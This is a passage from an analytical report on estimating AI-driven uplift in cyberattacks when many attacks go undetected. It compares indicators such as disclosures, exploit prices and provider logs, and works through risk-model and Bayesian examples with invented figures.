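When totals do appear, they may overstate the growth in attacks. If manufacturers learn of 100 exploited flaws a year and the law raises the number they disclose from 60 to 90, the count rises by half even though attacks haven't increased. The first year's total is therefore best used as a new baseline. Comparisons between later years will be more reliable once manufacturers are used to the rule, although the totals will still omit flaws they don't know about.

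### Whether visibility will shrink

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that observers may soon be much less able to see how attackers, especially the most sophisticated, use AI. Attackers have a reason to leave hosted models if open-weight models become comparably cost-effective, if providers' safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model. They may also move from public forums to private channels, and their models may get better at avoiding detection.

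By December 2026, these conditions were at least partly met. Open-weight models were only months behind, and the NCSC's account of familiar weaknesses suggests that many attacks don't require the strongest model. The essay also describes the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as extremely restrictive.

The best reason to doubt the forecast is that attackers still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in September Google found attackers stealing access to paid AI services. The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers suggests that this demand continued into November. Stolen access hides the attacker's identity, but the provider can still see the requests.

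A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal against difficult targets. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's Zero Energy range. But both models ran without their cyber safeguards, so an attacker with ordinary access might gain much less from the newer model.

Running an open-weight model privately can leave other evidence. Large models need expensive hardware, which many attackers will have to rent or steal. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes decoy AI servers that recorded an intruder setting up an AI hacking agent to attack someone else. Zenity sells AI security products, but the case shows how an attacker who avoids a major provider can still be logged elsewhere.

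AI may also bring in more careless attackers. In the controlled study by Yu and colleagues, people with an AI agent went outside the permitted targets far more often than people without one. According to the essay, defenders will likely collect more data as AI attacks become common, even as the most advanced attacks become harder to detect.

These objections apply mainly to ordinary criminals. A government that owns its hardware, builds its own tools and selects its targets can avoid appearing in most of these sources. Evidence about common attacks could therefore improve while evidence about the most capable attackers gets worse.

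The number of accounts that AI providers ban could hold steady even as more attackers use AI. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, 80% of them through hosted models, and providers catch a quarter of those 800, or 200. A year later, 2,000 attackers use AI, but only 40% use hosted models. That is still 800 attackers, so providers that catch a quarter would again find 200. Forensic firms and decoy operators could help correct for this by publishing the share of identified AI attacks that used hosted models. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, an evaluator would know to double the later provider count before comparing it with the earlier one.

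## Weighing the indicators and combining them into an estimate

An evaluator can use one indicator to correct another only after working out how each one errs. The table below compares the main indicators, starting with those that are most reliable when the attacker is careful.

| Indicator | What it measures | Effect of concealment | Can attackers change it cheaply? | Usual lag | Attackers it still covers |
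|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | What models can do or how much they help people | None on the result, but private models go untested | No | Weeks to months | Anyone with a similar model |
| Overlap among defenders | How often separate searchers find the same flaw | Too low, because silent finders are missing | No | Weeks | Those who search common software with common tools |
| Leaks and searches of old records | What attackers once held or did | Incomplete, but attackers can't undo it | No | Years | Those who lost files or left traces |
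| Exploit prices | What buyers offer or pay | Could go either way, because private sales and homemade exploits are missing | Partly | Months to years | Those who buy exploits |
| Total disclosures | Flaws that defenders publish | Attackers' own finds are missing | No | Weeks to months | None directly |
| Government disclosure records | Flaws that one government reports | Flaws it keeps are missing | Only that government can | A year or more | One state |
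| Lists of exploited flaws | Flaws that investigators connect to attacks | Too low, and growth is too low if hiding improves | Yes | Days to years | Those who attack widely |
| Breach reports | Attacks that victims notice and report | Too low | Spies can, extortionists can't | Days to months | Ransomware gangs |
| Code traces and decoys | Signs of AI in attacks | Usually too low | Yes | Days to months | Careless attackers |
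| Provider logs | Use of hosted models | Too low once attackers run their own models | Yes | Days to months | Users of hosted models |

### Why attackers' control matters most

The last four indicators in the table seem the most relevant because they record real attacks or attackers. But attackers can easily lower the detection share, and the evaluator may never find out.

Attackers have much less influence over tests and duplicate reports. A criminal group can't stop two honest researchers from reporting the same flaw, and it could inflate the duplicate rate only by disclosing flaws it might have used. The weakness of these indicators is that the evaluator has to infer attackers' behavior from defenders' behavior. More research can reduce errors in that inference, whereas attackers can respond to better monitoring by hiding better.

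Even an indicator that attackers can't control can be a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations also rose, to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending on finding flaws, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the rise came from a better model. The tests were clearer evidence about exploit building, but no test that was still hard enough measured the ability to find flaws in source code.

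Leaks rank below tests and overlap because they arrive late and cover few attackers, so they are most useful for checking old estimates.

The ranking also depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to its victim to get paid, so breach reports are among the best evidence about ransomware. Most of the lower half of the table is nearly useless for evaluating an intelligence agency that builds its own tools, so the evaluator has to rely mainly on tests and the occasional leak.

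### A published risk model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts to turn evidence about AI capability into estimates of harm. They modeled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one, they multiplied four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

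In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, the starting values without AI were 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. That comes to about $102 million a year. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because the attacker has to complete every step, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and encrypting files.

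The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from bug bounty programs. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the full procedure.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered these questions for the small-company ransomware scenario. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. A simulation repeatedly drew values from the resulting ranges to produce a range for total harm.

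Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the number without it:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts each, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts each, without AI)

For small-company ransomware, the simulated experts' most likely values with late-2025 AI were about 12 groups making 215 attempts each. Dividing 12 × 215 by the baseline of 10 × 200 gives a volume uplift of about 1.3. This figure is rough because the paper calculates its own from averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. Volume uplift leaves out any improvement in the chance of success, which the paper measures separately as efficacy uplift.

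With late-2025 AI, estimated total harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the no-AI estimates, which lowered the averages. The espionage result is therefore very weak evidence that AI doesn't help spies.

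For the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm with late-2025 AI ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

They also modeled a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and estimated that total harm would be higher than with late-2025 models. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially solved Cybench, so part of that hypothetical had already become real.

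### Inputs that hidden attacks leave unsupported

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are the least supported inputs. Murray and colleagues found no direct figures for attempts per ransomware group, so they made three rough calculations. They got 150 attempts a year based on the working time of a ten-person gang, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on how often a gang would need to succeed to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

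Hidden attacks affect the estimate of 350 attempts, which is based on each gang member succeeding three or four times a year and one attempt in ten working. If half of all successes were missing from the records, the same calculation would give 700 attempts. Ransomware is one of the more visible crimes, so the equivalent estimates for espionage are probably much less accurate.

The chance of success is hard to check as well, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims can report only attacks they notice. Estimates of damage have better support, since companies report ransoms and recovery costs in surveys, although their answers vary greatly from year to year.

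Errors in the starting values affect estimates of total harm more than estimates of uplift. If the true number of attempts without AI were 400 instead of 200, the estimated harm would double, but a 30% increase from AI would still be 30%. This holds only if hidden attackers gain as much from AI as visible ones. If visible attempts rise from 100 to 120 and hidden ones from 100 to 300, volume uplift is 1.2 among visible attackers but 2.1 overall.

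SaferAI, the research group that led the project, lists other limits in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. The model treats its factors as independent and assumes that defenses stay the same, and nobody had yet checked its estimates against real incidents. A critic in the comments below the article suggested that asking experts directly for total yearly damage would work better. Experts could then allow for attackers who attack more often when attacks prove profitable, or for companies that spend more on defense as losses grow. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a detailed model shows where experts disagree. It hopes to use both methods and compare the results, which seems sensible because a large gap would suggest that the detailed model had left something out.

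### Combining three indicators

An evaluator can also start from the indicators and ask how well each possible level of uplift explains them. In an invented example, uplift is the yearly number of zero-day attacks with AI divided by the number without it. It could be 1× (no effect), 3× or 10×, and the evaluator considers these equally likely at first.

Over the year, the evaluator sees a flat count of exploited zero-days, more duplicate reports and steady exploit prices. The evaluator then judges how likely each observation would be at each level of uplift. A flat count gets a likelihood of 0.5 if AI had no effect and 0.3 if uplift were 10×. It would still be possible at 10× because attackers might have become better at hiding. The increase in duplicates is evidence for uplift, since tools that lead many honest people to the same flaws can probably help attackers too.

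| | 1× | 3× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat zero-day count | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| More duplicate reports | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Steady prices | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| Probability with all three | 27% | 43% | 29% |
| Probability without the count | 21% | 42% | 38% |

The products add up to 0.184, and dividing each one by that total gives the probabilities. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The percentages don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

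Now suppose attackers hide so well that the count would be flat at any level of uplift. The count then provides no information, and the evaluator should leave it out. Leaving it out raises the probability of a tenfold increase from 29% to 38% and lowers the probability of no effect from 27% to 21%. The probabilities change because the evaluator has removed a reason to doubt uplift, not because hidden attacks are evidence of it.

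The estimate is more sensitive to the duplicates. They might have increased simply because more people were looking for flaws, in which case the increase would be fairly likely even without uplift. If the evaluator raises that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of no effect rises from 27% to 43%. In this example, finding out how many people searched would be more useful than collecting another year of zero-day counts.

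### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the indicators are independent once the level of uplift is known, and many are not. Suppose the evaluator consults three catalogs of exploited zero-days, finds all three flat, and treats them as separate pieces of evidence. The likelihood for 10× is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 instead of 0.3. After including duplicates and prices as before, the evaluator would put the probability of a tenfold increase at 16%, down from 29%.

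If all three catalogs rely on the same security firms, an attack those firms miss won't appear in any of them. The second and third catalogs then add almost no evidence, and the correct figure stays close to 29%. Treating the catalogs as independent causes the largest error when attackers are hiding, because hiding keeps the counts in all three flat and makes the evaluator more confident that nothing has changed.

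*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence others and probabilities showing how strongly. An evaluator could include attackers' skill at hiding as a separate quantity, with arrows to every catalog.

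For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers hide well, and that good hiding would keep the count flat 90% of the time, whatever the uplift. If they don't hide well, the earlier likelihoods apply. With a single catalog, the likelihoods of a flat count become 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and the final probabilities are 23%, 42% and 35%. The flat count also raises the probability that attackers hide well from 50% to 70%, so in this case the evaluator learns more about hiding than about uplift.

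A network can't supply missing data, and its structure may be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for security products. Ten reports from companies that sell similar products could share that bias, so they shouldn't count as ten independent sources.

### How to report the estimate

An evaluator should give a separate range for each type of attacker, along with the detection share it assumes. A summary might look like this, with invented figures:

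| Attackers | 80% range for uplift in yearly attacks | Assumed detection share | Main evidence | Revise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gangs | 1.5× to 3× | 40% to 70% | Breach reports and controlled tests | March 2027 |
| Customers of spyware vendors | 1× to 4× | 10% to 40% | Lists of exploited flaws and prices | March 2027 |
| State agencies | 1× to 10× | 1% to 20% | Controlled tests and old leaks | March 2027, or after a major leak |

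A single average would hide how much less the evaluator knows about state agencies. Stating the detection share also lets readers who disagree with it recalculate the result.

The evaluator should write down predictions before the data arrive, because otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm a favored theory. Someone convinced that uplift is large could explain a rise as more attacks and a flat count as better hiding. Google, for example, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and chance alone could move the 2026 count to anywhere between 66 and 118. The evaluator could define that range as flat in advance and record how likely a count within it would be at each level of uplift.

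Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a whole model in a similar way, by giving it only the data from before a known incident and checking whether it would have predicted what followed. For hidden attacks, this test may not be possible until a leak or a search of old records reveals them.

Each estimate also needs a date for revision. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly an estimate can become outdated. In February 2026, the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the revised trend. A revision should also reconsider which attacks and causes the model includes, since new numbers can't correct for an attack or cause that the model leaves out.

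Finally, an evaluator should never treat a lack of recorded attacks as proof that none took place. If each attack has an independent chance d of entering the record, the chance that n attacks leave no record is

(1 − d)ⁿ

With a detection share of 50%, five attacks would leave no record only 3% of the time, so an empty record is good evidence that there were fewer than five. With a detection share of 5%, even 20 attacks would leave no record 36% of the time, and the chance of recording at least one reaches 95% only at 59 attacks. The evaluator should therefore report that, if the detection share was 5%, there were probably fewer than 59 attacks. If attackers have a method that nobody can detect, the record sets no limit on the number of attacks.

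### Whether such wide ranges can guide decisions

Even a range as wide as no effect to a tenfold increase can help a manager or minister make a decision. Many decisions depend only on whether a measure is worth its cost, and the answer may be the same across much of the range.

Suppose a hospital group would lose $200,000 a year to zero-day attacks if attackers had no AI, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of attacks. Better monitoring of its internal network would halve the losses. The monitoring would save $100,000 a year if uplift is 1×, $300,000 at 3× and $1 million at 10×. With the probabilities from all three indicators, the expected saving is about $450,000 a year. Leaving out the zero-day count raises it to about $520,000.

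If the monitoring costs $300,000 a year, the group should buy it whether or not the zero-day count is informative, even though there is a substantial chance the monitoring will save less than it costs. At $600,000, the group should decline either way. Whether the count is informative affects the decision only if the price falls between the two expected savings, so only then would it be worth paying to find out.

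The objection is stronger when a decision depends on whether uplift exceeds a fixed limit. If a regulator wanted to restrict any model that increased attacks more than fivefold, the example would give a 29% to 38% chance that the limit had been passed. Statistics can't determine whether that chance is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about the level of risk a society should tolerate, and note that the people exposed to cyberattacks often have little say in setting that level.

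Nuclear safety offers a precedent for using imperfect estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes the first major study of reactor accident probabilities, published in the United States in 1975. The study drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the disasters regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. Reactor operators had far better records of their equipment than anyone has of hidden attacks, though, so estimates of hidden uplift may improve more slowly.

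Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Hidden attacks make waiting riskier because they delay the evidence. While the range of uplift estimates is wide, the safest choices are measures that would be worthwhile even if uplift is small, such as tested backups, and measures that are easy to reverse.
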